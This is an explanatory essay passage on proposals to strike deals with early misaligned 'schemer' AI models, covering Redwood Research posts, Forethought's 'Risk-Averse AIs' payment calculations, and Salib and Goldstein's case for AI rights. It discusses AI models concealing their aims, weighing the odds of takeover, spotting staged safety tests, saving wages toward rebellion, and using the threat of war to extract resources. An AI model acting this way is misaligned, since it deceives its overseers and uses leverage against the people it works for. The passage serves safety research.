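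Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical AI company in March 2028 that has automated its software engineering and is about to train a much more capable model. Its safety team cannot tell whether the current model is secretly working against it. According to a co-author's summary, an AI strong enough to take over would probably refuse a deal, but a weaker one might have no better option than to accept. By admitting its aims, the weaker AI could help the company prevent a takeover by more dangerous successors.

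The smallest share a weaker model would accept in a deal depends on its attitude to risk. If it had a 2% chance of taking over and would lose nothing by fighting, a risk-neutral model would want more than 2% of all resources. A model whose utility is the square root of its resources would settle for slightly more than 0.04%, since 0.02² = 0.0004. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* argued that models whose gains level off at very large scales would accept such a tiny fraction of future resources that it would be a great waste not to make them credible offers. The same commenter suggested varying the training data between generations, so that a misaligned model could not count on the next one sharing its aims. That would make waiting less attractive.

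Each side would have trouble believing the other. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that people control much of what an AI system sees, so the system would struggle to judge whether an offer is real. Many safety tests, including the blackmail experiments, also work by deceiving the model. A model that knew about such tests would have good reason to treat a generous offer as another test.

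If a company rewards models for confessing to scheming, a confession is only weak evidence that a model is scheming. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying a model for an admission and paying it more for compelling evidence. Researchers could also treat a model's willingness to accept a deal as evidence of scheming, and use that evidence to find training methods that make scheming less likely.

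*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends starting with deals that both sides can complete and check in the near term, so that neither has to trust long-term promises. Finding a security hole would suit such a deal well. Companies may most want to buy research on how to give later models the right aims, but that work is a poor fit because it may take years to learn whether it was any good.

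### Training agents to avoid gambles

Companies could lower the price of a deal by training their models to be risk-averse. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, proposes models that would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. In its main example, a model with wealth of *w* dollars has the utility

u(w) = 1 – e^(–0.01w)

The risk-averse model's utility can never exceed 1, even if it gains the whole universe. Suppose it has a 50% chance of taking over and assigns a 51% chance to people paying what they promise. It accepts an offer of *x* dollars if 0.51 × u(x) is greater than 0.50, which requires about $394. A risk-neutral model with the same chance of success would accept only an offer of more than half the universe, even if payment were certain. If the risk-averse model assigns a 90% chance to payment, the minimum offer it accepts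 falls to about $81.

At a 10% annual discount rate, $394 spread over time comes to about 10 cents a day. If copies of a model cared only about their own pay, the company would have to pay each one separately, but a million copies would cost only about $100,000 a day. The essay recommends paying many times more than the minimum because estimates of the model's attitude to risk may be wrong and AI systems may deserve fair treatment.

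No payment is enough to deter a model that thinks it is more likely to succeed in taking over than to be paid. For example, a model that sees a 90% chance of taking over and an 80% chance that the offer will be honored would rebel whatever the sum. The scheme is therefore meant for models that are dangerous but unsure they would succeed. People could then use these models' work to help make stronger models safe.

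Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because a model that cared almost entirely about certainty would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it than earn $394 with a 51% chance of being paid. A much less risk-averse model can still be affordable. If the model's coefficient were 0.000001 instead of 0.01, its price would rise to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might be good value for a system that could do the work of many researchers.

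*Risk-Averse AIs* argues that training could plausibly succeed because risk aversion is a broad target and developers can easily reward it accurately. Testing for risk aversion may be harder. The less risk-averse model is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, so in ordinary financial choices it would look almost the same as a risk-neutral one. Developers would have to test it at enormous stakes, where a model is most likely to recognise that the choice is staged.

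### Whether lawful wealth would help a later takeover

*Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges that a model might save its wages for a rebellion, but argues that 10 cents a day would probably make little difference to systems that may already be running companies and advising governments. The essay compares the payments to expensive wine that a dictator gives his generals. The wine does little to help them stage a coup but may make them less inclined to try. A very risk-averse model would also avoid the risky investments that could turn its wages into a fortune.

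This reply does not cover property rights on the scale that Salib and Goldstein propose, which would let AI systems build up large businesses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that giving AI systems more freedom could speed up people's loss of influence, or make a takeover easier because the systems would start from a stronger position. It says that more freedom could also reduce the systems' incentive to deceive people and seize power, since they could pursue their goals openly.

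Salib and Goldstein respond that rights would add to the danger only if an AI system was already strong enough to threaten people, used its wealth to become much stronger, and ended up with nothing to fear from war or gain from trade. They would try to prevent this by attaching duties to the rights: AI systems could not improve or copy themselves without oversight, or buy weapons or political influence, and they would have to disclose how they used their computing power. People could also prepare a way to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt a victorious AI more than it would hurt people. The duties would work only if the system still valued its legal position and regulators could detect violations.

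Salib and Goldstein conclude that, where rights make any difference, they are more likely to reduce the risk than to increase it. Whether this holds depends on how long trade lasts. Suppose that without rights the two sides would fight soon and people would win 70% of the time, but after years of trade people would win only 10% of the time. If *r* is the chance that trade never breaks down, people avoid defeat with probability r + 0.1(1 – r), which is above 70% only if *r* is more than two-thirds. Salib and Goldstein treat an early conflict as practically certain without rights. If monitoring and restricted access instead gave people a 90% chance of staying in control without rights, *r* would have to be above 89% for rights to be the safer choice.

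Even a lasting peace could leave people with little influence. In the bargaining model, an agent's peaceful share rises with its chance of winning. If AI systems had a 95% chance of winning a war but would lose a tenth of everything by fighting it, they could demand at least 85% without fighting. People might still be richer than they are now, as in the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but they would keep their share only as long as the AI systems found peace worthwhile.
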